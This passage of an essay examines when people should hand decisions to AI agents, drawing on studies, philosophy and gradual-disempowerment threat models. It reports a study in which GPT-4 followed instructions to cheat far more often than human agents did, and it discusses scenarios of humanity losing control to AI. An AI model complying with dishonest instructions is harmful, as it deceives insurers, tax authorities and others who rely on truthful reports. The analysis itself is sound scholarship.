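On money, people split almost evenly between the extremes, so many would side with Ruth and many would think her reckless. People who trusted the AI more wanted to hand over more, and those who worried that life would become less fulfilling wanted to hand over less. Once Wheeler and colleagues had allowed for such factors, whether a task affected the well-being of people the respondent cared about made no detectable difference to how much they wanted to hand over, though many moral philosophers would expect it to matter a great deal.

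Wheeler and colleagues also distinguish between handing over the work and handing over the authority. One respondent wanted the AI to act "autonomously, but I want to approve and review major changes", handing over nearly all the work but keeping the final say. They describe this as a recurring wish, but only 8.8 per cent of the written answers explicitly asked to keep review, approval or an override, while 48 per cent asked the AI to carry out the task itself. The true share of people who want the final say is probably higher, since many would take it for granted.

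Keeping authority is also harder than asking for it. *Behavioural feasible set* (2026) explains economists' distinction between formal authority, the right to decide, and real authority, which goes to whoever controls the information and the initiative. In a Stack Overflow survey of 1,100 developers and other workers, reported in eWeek's *85% Reject an AI Boss*, 63 per cent said they rarely or never let agents run entirely on autopilot. Yet users of Claude Code approve nearly all of its permission prompts, so much of the authority people insist on keeping may be only formal.

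### Paying to decide

People will give up money to keep control of a decision. Bartling, Fehr and Herz (2013), in *The Intrinsic Value of Decision Rights*, measured how much with 69 people who each held the right to run a small project. The holder could choose between two versions of the project and decide how much costly effort to put into making it succeed, or leave both choices to another participant, who usually preferred the other version. She had to state the minimum effort she would require from the other participant in order to delegate.

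At that level she should have been indifferent between deciding and delegating. The researchers then turned each option into a plain lottery that didn't mention who had made the choices, and asked how much money she would accept instead of each. If deciding had no value in itself, the two lotteries should have been worth the same to her. On average, people valued the delegation lottery 16.7 per cent more, so someone whose own decision was worth £100 to her would give it up only for something worth about £117.

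About 83 per cent of the holders put a positive value on deciding, and the value rose with the stakes. It was also higher when the other participant's interests were closer to the holder's, so fear of betrayal can't be the main explanation.

The delegates in that experiment were people, whereas *The intrinsic value of choice* (Bobadilla-Suarez, Sunstein and Sharot, 2017) used algorithms. Its 50 participants repeatedly picked one of two coloured shapes, either to win £10 or to avoid losing £10. The outcomes were random, so participants could not expect to be right more than half the time. They could then pass each choice to a computer adviser after seeing its success rate and fee.

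To make the most money, participants should have delegated in half of the trials, but they did so in only about 29 per cent. They kept the choice nearly half the time when delegating was the better bet, and delegated only 5 per cent of the time when keeping the choice was better. Using an adviser that was right nine times in ten and charged £1 for each success would have earned about £8 per trial on average, compared with £5 for guessing, yet the average participant was undecided about using it. Overconfidence explained only some of this. After allowing for how good people thought they were, the "control premium", or the money they would forgo to keep the choice, was still £2.50 when they stood to win and £3.53 when they stood to lose.

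### When is it a mistake?

The participants also estimated fairly accurately how well they had delegated, so they seem to have known that choosing for themselves cost them money. Knowingly giving up £2.50 for the satisfaction of choosing isn't obviously more foolish than spending it on a coffee.

Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues suspect that people prefer to choose as a rule of thumb, because what they pick for themselves usually suits them better and picking teaches them what to pick next time. Neither benefit applied to the shapes, because nobody had a favourite shape and the delegation rounds gave no feedback. Both apply to Ruth's dinner, since she would struggle to describe her tastes to an agent and she finds out when she eats whether she chose well. It would be a mistake for her to keep a decision because she wrongly believed she was better at it.

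It is also a different matter when the choice leaves someone else worse off. In *Choose Your Agent*, Zhu, Thain and colleagues (2026) had 243 people bargain over coloured chips in groups of three, with the same AI in three roles. As an adviser it proposed trades for the player to accept or change, as a coach it commented on the player's own proposals, and as a delegate it traded for the player. The adviser was preferred by 44 per cent of players and the delegate by 19 per cent. But the group's total gains rose significantly only in games with a delegate, because players who had the adviser or the coach often altered or ignored the AI's better offers. The delegates' offers also raised the gains of players trading without help by 21.6 per cent.

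When players kept control, the other people at the table therefore bore some of the loss. The researchers had assigned each player's preferences, however, so the AI, unlike Ruth's agent, could not misjudge what its player wanted.

### Bearing the weight

All this concerns what people would like to keep. The philosopher Christine Susienka, in *Bearing the Moral Weight* (2026), argues that there are decisions people ought to keep whether they like it or not. She has in mind judges, doctors and citizens, who owe something to particular people because of their role. Her argument runs roughly as follows:

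1. Everyone is entitled to "recognition respect", a term from the philosopher Stephen Darwall for the respect people deserve simply as human moral agents.
2. When a decision will change someone's life, this respect requires somebody to bear its moral weight. That person must understand what it means for this particular life and endorse it as their own judgement.
3. An AI system can't do this, because it has no self-consciousness and doesn't share human vulnerability.
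4. If a judge passes on an AI's sentence without making it her own, nobody bears the weight.
5. The judge therefore fails to respect the defendant's dignity, even if she would have passed the same sentence herself.

Susienka adds that the judge's own dignity suffers. People develop as moral agents by taking responsibility, and a judge who has to impose a harsh sentence in person may come to ask whether the law should be so harsh. She concludes that people should have a right to a human decision in at least some high-stakes cases, and that the public should work out which.

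Most people would recognise the first half of this argument. A patient whose doctor reads a terminal diagnosis from a screen and leaves the room has reason to complain, even if the diagnosis is right. The third premise is more disputable, since nobody has settled which systems, if any, could be conscious. But Susienka adds that even an AI able to bear the weight would lack the relationship that gives the doctor her duty.

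Her complaint that statistical systems treat people as "kinds" is weaker. She writes that we can learn nothing about an individual case from probability, but a patient who learns that 90 per cent of people with her condition recover has learnt something useful about her own prospects. Human doctors routinely rely on such figures.

### A better judge, and a defendant who wants one

Susienka mostly assumes that the machine and the human expert reach the same conclusion. But if human judges wrongly imprisoned 50 of every 1,000 defendants and a machine would wrongly imprison only 20, leaving the decisions to judges would put 30 more innocent people in prison. Any of those 30 could reasonably prefer being released by a machine to being wrongly imprisoned by a judge who looked them in the eye.

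Susienka accepts that the machine may sometimes be the best option all things considered, and asks people to be clear about what they are giving up. Her argument therefore doesn't show that judges must never hand over the decision, because a large enough gain in accuracy could outweigh the loss.

She also gives good reasons to doubt that the gain is as simple as 50 against 20. A bank's system may be designed to avoid bad loans even if that means turning away reliable borrowers, and its makers can still call it accurate. COMPAS, the risk score in the Loomis case, more often wrongly labelled black defendants as likely to reoffend, and more often wrongly labelled white defendants as unlikely to. The company that owns it rejects many of these criticisms. Weighing the machine's accuracy against the defendant's dignity therefore requires knowing who would suffer its mistakes.

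AI should also be compared with judges as they are. A magistrate who gets through 40 cases in a morning may not bear the weight of any of them. Susienka would answer that this is a reason to improve the courts, and that turning to AI amounts to giving up on them. That is a fair reply to a government, but it is less useful to someone whose hearing is days away.

A defendant might ask for the machine because the local judges have a record of treating people like him badly. Susienka doesn't think anyone should stop him. This concession is larger than it looks, because the respect in her first argument is owed to the defendant, and he can waive it. Her second argument remains, but it would be strange to make him face a judge he distrusts for the sake of the judge's moral development.

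He does have to make the request freely. If the machine could hear his case tomorrow and a judge only after he had spent eight months in a cell, choosing the machine would be weak evidence of what he prefers. His consent also doesn't cover others with a stake in the case, such as the victim, who may want a person to decide.

### Cheating at one remove

Handing over a decision can also change what people are prepared to do. Nils Köbis and colleagues tested this in 13 studies with more than 8,000 participants, published in *Nature* in 2025. The figures here come from the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behavior*. In the main task, participants saw a die roll and reported the number, earning more money for higher numbers. Some reported it themselves, and others delegated the reporting to a machine in one of three ways.

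| How the number was reported | Participants who stayed honest |
|---|---|
| They reported it themselves | 95% |
| They told the machine what to report for each roll | About 75% |
| They chose an honest, partly honest or dishonest player's data to train it on | About half |
| They set a scale running from "maximize accuracy" to "maximize profit" | 12–16% |

People cheated more when their instructions were vaguer. With the scale, they could ask for profit and let the machine supply the false number, without having to type or even think of one.

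The study's design may explain part of the drop, since a researcher who offers a setting marked "maximize profit" could seem to permit its use. But the same thing could easily happen in Ruth's kitchen, because "keep costs down" is a similar instruction. If an insurer asks whether every outside door has a good lock, answering yes gets the lowest price, even if it isn't true. Ruth wouldn't tell that lie on the phone, but she might not ask how the agent got such a good price.

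Human delegates were also more likely to refuse. When told to cheat as much as possible, people acting as agents complied 42 per cent of the time in the die task, compared with 93 per cent for GPT-4. In a game about declaring income for tax, the figures were 26 and 61 per cent. The models tested are old now, and newer ones may refuse more often. But a clerk's refusal to falsify a form is a safeguard, and his employer may not notice it until she has replaced him.

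None of this moves the responsibility to the machine. A person who sets the scale to profit knows roughly what she is asking for, and by the tracing condition for meaningful human control she is answerable for what follows. But she feels less answerable. The best remedy the researchers found was a user instruction that explicitly forbade cheating in that task, though it didn't stop all the cheating. Ruth could add a line to her postcard: "Never tell an insurer anything untrue, even if it costs us more." She could then delegate the form, but she should still read the answers before they go out in her name.

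### The case for letting go

Some arguments for keeping decisions in human hands depend on the decider being rested, fair and well informed, but many people have to rely on one who isn't. A tenant whose landlord dislikes his accent might do much better with a system that applies the same published rules to everybody. Machines don't remove arbitrary power by themselves, as COMPAS shows, and a secret rule can be as arbitrary as a landlord's whim. The tenant gains if he can see the rules and challenge the result, perhaps by asking for a human to intervene, as Article 22 of the GDPR allows in some cases.

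Deciding can also be a burden. *Deciding for others alters metacognition leading to responsibility aversion* treats delegation as a possible cost, because the person gives up control, and a possible benefit, because it frees her from responsibility for the outcome. Someone in the middle of chemotherapy may want to hand over the gas bill for good, and it would be cruel to tell her that she is neglecting her agency. Healthy people also want to trade some choice for security. *Formalizing the fundamental Faustian bargain* describes this trade as a basis of social life, since people give up some freedom of choice to employers and governments in return for protection and a living.

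Relief from some tasks can even help people bear the moral weight that concerns Susienka. A daughter who spends her evenings on funding forms, for example, has less patience left for her father.

### Ruth's decisions, sorted

*Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (2025) proposes that AI agents take routine decisions with clear measures of success and limited risk, while people keep long-term decisions, new ones that call for value judgements, and those with serious or irreversible safety risks. This division would suit many households, but it leaves out whose life the decision affects. Ruth's willingness is a strong reason to let her hand over a decision when the consequences are mostly hers and she can change her mind, but a much weaker one when she can't go back, which was Mill's objection to a contract of slavery, or when the consequences fall on someone who hasn't agreed.

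| Decision | For handing it over | For keeping it | A sensible split |
|---|---|---|---|
| Groceries | Saves hours, and mistakes are cheap | She may enjoy it, and her tastes are hard to describe | Hand over whatever she doesn't enjoy |
| Home insurance | The agent can compare far more policies | A bad choice could be ruinous, and the insurer relies on her answers | Hand over the comparison, set limits, read the answers |
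| Her father's care | The paperwork is exhausting | It is his life, and a move is hard to undo | Hand over the search and the forms, and decide with him |
| Her vote | She has little time, and the agent can read every manifesto | She is helping to choose who governs other people | Use it to find things out, and choose herself |

Suppose Arthur has a fall and can't manage his stairs any more. The agent could find out which care homes have a room, compare their inspection reports and fill in the forms, and Ruth should probably let it. But if Arthur can still decide whether to move, that decision is his, and Ruth can't delegate it. If he can't, somebody has to judge whether he would rather be near Nell or near his old friends. The agent might guess well from years of emails, but his daughters have obligations to him that software doesn't, and he would want one of them to tell him the decision.

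He might also say, "Let the computer pick, I don't want you two quarrelling," and then they could let it pick with a clear conscience. If Ruth were too worn out to think straight, she would do better to ask Nell or a social worker to decide than to force herself. Even if Ruth decided, the agent would have some of the authority if it chose the three homes on her list, so she should ask what it left out and why.

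Voting is the hardest decision to hand over. Britain already lets a voter appoint a proxy to go to the polling station and vote as she asks. An agent could also help Ruth choose, as a newspaper or a trade union does. If it chose for her, the result of the election would almost certainly be the same, so by Sunstein's test of minimising errors and effort combined, she should let it.

But that sum ignores the purpose of a vote. Suppose the agent could predict Ruth's vote correctly 97 times in 100. Officials could then count predictions instead of ballots and usually get the same winner, but the government would no longer have to persuade anyone. Susienka draws on the American philosopher John Dewey's idea that democracy needs every adult to help form the values by which people live together. To do that, Ruth has to make up her own mind, however predictable her vote is. She may do so lazily or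 on a whim, and she can change it the night before the election.

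## Can many sensible choices to delegate leave society with less control?

People's shopping choices affect others, as their votes do, but they don't shop for that purpose. Ruth's father Arthur resents having an agent, which he has partly because his insurer closed its phone line. Suppose the insurer closed it because hardly anyone rang any more, now that customers like Ruth and Nell had agents. Both daughters acted reasonably, and neither could have kept the line open by herself. Ruth can fully control her own arrangement while everyone, including her, loses influence over which alternatives remain available.

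### A thousand households

Imagine a town of 1,000 households. A household that hands its shopping and bills to an AI agent saves time and money worth £20 a month. But local shops lose some business, the insurer's phone line gets fewer calls, and the council has less reason to keep a clerk at the counter. Suppose these effects cost the town £50 a month for each household that delegates, and all 1,000 households share that cost equally, at 5p each.

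A household deciding whether to delegate compares the £20 it would gain with the 5p its own choice would cost it. Delegating leaves it £19.95 better off whatever its neighbours do, so every household delegates. Each then gains £20 but loses 1,000 × 5p = £50, leaving it £30 worse off than if nobody had delegated.

| Households that delegate | Each one that delegates | Each one that refuses | Whole town |
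|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | £0 | £0 |
| 1 | +£19.95 | −£0.05 | −£30 |
| 400 | £0 | −£20 | −£12,000 |
| 999 | −£29.95 | −£49.95 | −£29,970 |
| 1,000 | −£30 | – | −£30,000 |

The town loses from the first delegation onwards, but until 400 households have delegated, those with agents can truthfully say they have gained. By the end, a household that cancels in protest only makes itself poorer.

These figures are invented, and the result depends on the assumptions behind them. If each delegation cost the town £15 instead of £50, universal delegation would leave it £5,000 a month better off. Agents can also benefit people who don't use them. In Zhu and colleagues' bargaining game, players who traded without help gained more when others had an AI trading for them.

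The cost also has to be shared among many households. In a hamlet of two households, each would bear £25 of the cost of its own delegation, so neither would delegate.

The example also assumes that the households can't agree on a rule. If they could, all 1,000 would vote for a £50 charge on delegating, because each would be £30 better off if nobody delegated than if everyone did. A better rule might be for each household to pay £10 a month to keep the shops, the phone line and the clerk going, if that were enough. Everyone could then use an agent and still be £10 better off.

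Equal sharing is probably the least realistic assumption, since people with agents hardly miss a phone line. Suppose 900 households delegate, and the whole cost falls on the 100 that can't. Each of the 100 loses £450 a month, the other 900 keep their £20, and a proposal to charge for delegating loses by a wide margin. Arthur's complaint would then be about unfairness, because most of the town wouldn't want to go back.

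The damage may also come all at once. Suppose the insurer keeps its line open as long as 300 households use it, and closing it costs every household £50 a month. Then 700 households can delegate at no cost to anyone, but the next one to delegate closes the line and does £50,000 of damage a month. That household wouldn't delegate if it knew this would happen. But no household knows whether it will be the one that closes the line, and delegating for a gain of £20 a month pays as long as the chance of that is below 20 ÷ 50, or 40 per cent.

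British banking offers a partial precedent. The consumer group Which? has counted more than 6,000 branch closures since 2015, while customers were moving to apps. Closing branches also saves banks money, so customers' choices are only part of the cause. In 2023 Parliament gave the financial regulator powers to protect people's access to cash, a measure closer to the £10 rule than to the £50 charge. It is too early to measure how household agents will affect shops and phone lines.

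### Rule by algorithm

The clerk at the council counter is useful partly because people can ask her why the council decided as it did. John Danaher (2016), in *The Threat of Algocracy*, examines what happens when nobody can answer. "Algocracy" is his term for government in which algorithms structure and limit the ways people can take part. It doesn't require machines to seize power. Officials adopt each system for good reasons, such as speed or accuracy. His argument has three steps:

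1. Public decisions are legitimate only if people can take part in them and understand them.
2. Growing reliance on algorithms leaves less room for both.
3. Reliance on algorithms is therefore a threat to legitimate public decisions.

Danaher illustrates this with Amazon's warehouses, where software assigns each item to any free shelf, so very different products sit side by side. Workers can find things only if the software plots their route. They know the purpose is efficiency, but no human could keep track of where everything is.

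Danaher argues that citizens need to know more than the purpose of a system that has power over them, because treating people as equals means letting them examine and challenge the factors it relies on. He also doubts that governments will stick to systems people can understand. Companies and agencies keep their methods secret, machine learning produces rules that even its programmers can't always explain, and each new system interacts with many older ones.

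Danaher looks for ways to keep people involved without refusing algorithms altogether, because algorithms can catch tax evaders and might treat minorities more fairly than biased officials do. One option, close to Ruth's arrangement, is to give every citizen an AI assistant to help her understand the systems that govern her. Danaher objects that companies and governments would still hold most of the data, and that somebody else would have to build the assistant. He also points to the human-computer chess teams of the time, in which strong players did worse if they second-guessed the machine. Citizens with assistants might likewise end up taking advice they don't understand.

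This seems too pessimistic about explanation. If Arthur's assistant can tell him which rule cost him a benefit and how to appeal, he understands more than he would from the council's letter. The objection about who builds the assistant is stronger, especially if the council supplies it.

*The root of algocratic illegitimacy* disputes Danaher's first step. It argues that opacity makes a government illegitimate only when it leads to breaches of the public's rights or of duties owed to the public, and an algorithm doesn't seem to be the kind of thing that has such duties. Standards designed for human rulers may therefore not apply to it. But Arthur can still hold the council that bought the software to its duties.

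### When institutions stop needing people

Citizens in Danaher's account can still vote officials out, but *Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) argues that governments and companies may gradually lose their reasons to care what citizens want. It claims that institutions have served human interests only because they needed people to work, pay taxes, fight and pass on ideas. On this view, once machines do these things better or more cheaply, organisations that keep people involved will lose out to those that don't. This could happen without any AI system seeking power or anyone intending it.

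In *the economy*, people have influence because employers need their labour and sellers need them to spend their wages. Sharma and colleagues expect people to compete with teams of humans and AI before they compete with AI alone. Suppose one insurance broker in a town writes her own advice and another sends out whatever an AI drafts. If the second broker can serve five times as many clients, most of the town's insurance advice will soon reflect the AI's priorities, even though a human signs every letter.

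Tom Davidson, in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, replies that people would still own companies and land after wages disappeared, that AI could invest for them, and that governments could tax AI systems' income. He accepts that wealth would become very concentrated, because few people own much capital. People can also receive money without controlling how it is made or spent. Britain's tax authority is named for the King, but he has no say in how the government spends the taxes it collects.

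*Culture* has depended on people too, because ideas needed living people to spread them, and ideas that ruined their believers tended to die out. AI systems that produce most stories, news and arguments could spread such ideas without suffering the consequences. Davidson answers that people would still choose what to read and watch, that those who chose badly would visibly do worse, and that others would copy those who did well. This is plausible for obvious harms like addiction, but weaker when what people are offered changes what they want, as might happen if Ruth came to like the sponsored rice.

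States have needed taxpayers, soldiers and officials, any of whom can refuse to cooperate. *Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) compares a future state that lives off taxes on AI with oil states, which don't depend on their citizens' labour for revenue. The paper describes most citizens of Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman as living in abject poverty. That is wrong about Saudi Arabia and Oman, but those two are the better warning because their citizens are fairly comfortable and still have little say in how they are governed. Norway has oil money and a healthy democracy, but it was a democracy before it found oil. Its example supports the paper's proposal to tax AI use early, while governments still need their citizens.

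Davidson's main objection is that the few dozen people who lead the most powerful states and AI companies would see their own loss of power coming if their AI systems were honest with them, and could agree to prevent it. He thinks power is more likely to become concentrated in a few hands. He guesses that this, or a catastrophe caused by AI systems with the wrong goals, is ten times more likely than everyone losing power to AI that does as it's told.

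Kulveit's *Gradual Disempowerment Shell Games and Flinches* (2025) describes a pattern in such replies. When he says people may lose economic power, critics answer that the state will redistribute income. When he says the state may stop listening, they appeal to democratic culture, and when he raises culture, they return to the economy or the state. Each answer is reasonable alone, but the economy, the state and culture would all need people less at the same time. He also doubts that honest AI advisers would solve the problem for ordinary people, because powerful companies and governments will build the most capable systems and shape whom they serve.

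This disagreement matters a great deal to a president but much less to Ruth, because even if Davidson is right, she is not among the few dozen people who keep control of the future.

Another objection is that people fight back. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, argues that accounts like Kulveit's include feedback that worsens the problem but leave out feedback that would slow it. English textile workers broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and farm workers attacked threshing machines in the 1830s. Hollywood's writers went on strike in 2023 and won rules on AI. Jedlička also expects Europe, China and the United States to take different paths because their institutions differ. Even the King's example supports Jedlička's objection, since the Crown didn't lose its power quietly. Charles I was beheaded in 1649, and Parliament replaced James II forty years later.

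Jedlička is right that a smooth slide into less control is unlikely, but resistance doesn't guarantee a good outcome. He says that the machine-breakers' direct effect was often short-lived, and he expects people whose income depends on AI to defend it. The machine-breakers and the writers also feared for their living, whereas Ruth's agent saves her money and frees her evenings, so she has no reason to join a protest against it.

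Dependence on AI need not end in a permanent loss of control. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) sets two conditions for permanent disempowerment: people have lost meaningful influence, and they have no realistic way of ever restoring it. The test for Ruth at home is whether she could still take the decisions back, and the second condition applies the same test to a whole society. People could still hold formal authority when both conditions are met. The paper represents human influence as a number from 0 to 1, but notes that this number doesn't show how people share that influence. A score of 0.5 could describe a society where everyone has a moderate say, or one where a few people decide nearly everything.

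### Free to cancel

Ruth can cancel her agent tonight. But its maker can change what it does tomorrow, and so, through the maker, can a government.

The philosopher Philip Pettit has argued for decades that this kind of exposure is itself a loss of freedom. He holds that a person is unfree if somebody else *could* interfere at will, whereas on the more familiar view people are free as long as nobody does interfere. The classic example is an enslaved man whose kindly master lets him go where he likes but could change his mind at any time. Pettit calls such a relationship domination, which he defined in 1997 as having "a power of interference on an arbitrary basis" (quoted in Il Sole 24 Ore's *Mind the Economy / Justice 143*).

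Pettit holds that interference dominates a person, and so reduces her freedom, only if she doesn't control it. When Ruth tells her agent to hold any purchase over £200 until morning, she loses no freedom, because she controls the rule. She would lose freedom if the company added the same rule in an update and she couldn't remove it.

*Digital Domination* (2025) applies this idea to AI and concludes that AI already subjects its users to arbitrary and unaccountable power. That description fits some updates to AI models well. In *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (2025), Allouah, Besbes and colleagues had AI models shop in a simulated online store. The models often concentrated on a few products and ignored others entirely, and a new version of a model could drastically change which products sold. By updating its model, a company could therefore change what thousands of households eat without telling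 them, and perhaps without noticing the change itself.

Ruth is free to leave, and the risk of losing her gives the company a reason to consider her wishes. But if every rival can also change its agent overnight, she cannot escape this power by switching companies.

Leaving may also get harder over time. Jedlička describes how habit, money already spent and the need to fit in with everyone else lock in choices, even ones that weren't the best. His example is the width of Britain's railway tracks, which Parliament settled in 1846. Household agents are too new for anyone to have measured how strong this effect is.

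A common objection to Pettit's theory, associated with the philosopher Gerald Gaus, is that almost everyone could interfere with almost everyone else in some imaginable situation, so the theory counts people as unfree because of threats they barely feel. *Freedom as non-domination, robustness, and distant threats* responds by clarifying which possibilities the theory has to count. The objection is weak in Ruth's case because sending an update is routine for her provider, not a remote possibility.

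Governments have the same power indirectly, because they can order a company to block purchases or hand over logs. In Britain, Ruth could challenge such an order in court and vote against the ministers behind it, but a user in China couldn't count on courts independent of the Communist Party.

In *Domination and Subordination*, Pettit (2026) is willing to assume that if the domination of a group matters, it is because of the effect on its members. But members may need to act as a group to end it. One customer can't make a company give a month's notice of changes, let people keep the old version for a while or answer to an independent ombudsman, but a law could, and perhaps a union of 100,000 customers could too.

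### A town that stops experimenting

In *The philosophic turn for AI agents*, Philipp Koralus (2025) considers what a society loses when the same few systems guide everyone's choices. He starts from the dilemma that people may be overwhelmed by the number of decisions modern life demands if they don't use AI, but if they do, their priorities may increasingly come from outside themselves, in a kind of "autocomplete for life".

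Koralus compares AI guidance with "nudges", which change what people do without removing any options, such as enrolling staff in a pension by default but letting them opt out. Sunstein, the best-known defender of nudges, thinks they are inevitable because every choice has to be presented in some way, and that AI could improve them by tailoring them to the individual. Koralus answers that a default nobody designed differs from one somebody chose for a purpose, much as an old town's winding streets differ from a planned grid.

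His main argument is about learning. Markets and science work well because many people try different things and respond to the results. Suppose a small new insurer pays claims promptly. If a few of the 1,000 households try it and have claims paid after their kitchens flood, others hear about it. But if every household's agent ignores insurers with fewer than 500 reviews, nobody tries it and it never gets the reviews. Each household has a sensible policy, but the town never finds out that a better one was available.

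Koralus sees other dangers in guidance on this scale. If an agent steers each person differently, neighbours have no common experience to complain about. People also partly discover what they value by making decisions, so an agent that makes many decisions for them can shape the standards by which they judge it. When many people rely on the same criteria, others have more to gain from exploiting those criteria, and agencies already sell companies help with appearing in ChatGPT's answers.

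The argument is strongest if one system, or several that make similar choices, guides everybody. Competing agents that choose differently might try more insurers than tired humans do. The evidence so far gives some reason for concern. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), Kim and colleagues compared more than 350 models. On one set of test questions, when two models both answered wrongly, they gave the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time. The more accurate models made highly correlated errors even when they came from different companies. Answering test questions is different from buying groceries, but the findings suggest that a town with five brands of agent could have far fewer than five independent opinions.

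Old-fashioned nudges may be a weaker threat than chatbots that argue for a product. Koralus himself cites an analysis that found no evidence that nudges work after correcting for journals' preference for positive results. But the e-book experiment showed that such chatbots can influence people's choices.

Koralus instead wants AI that works more like Socrates, who taught by asking questions. Such a system would keep complexity manageable and help people inquire for themselves, without leading them to an answer a designer had chosen. Ruth's agent might ask, "If the kitchen flooded tomorrow, how would you pay for the first month?" Ruth and the family next door would each think about their own savings and might well choose different policies. Each household could then learn from how the other's policy turned out.

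Questions can steer people too, since whoever picks the question decides what they think about. The larger problem is that Ruth bought an agent to avoid questions, and people in the experiment on choosing meals disliked the designs that made them think. The town's problem with shops and phone lines would also arise here, because Ruth would spend her own evening working out which insurer to try, and most of the benefit would go to neighbours who copied her.
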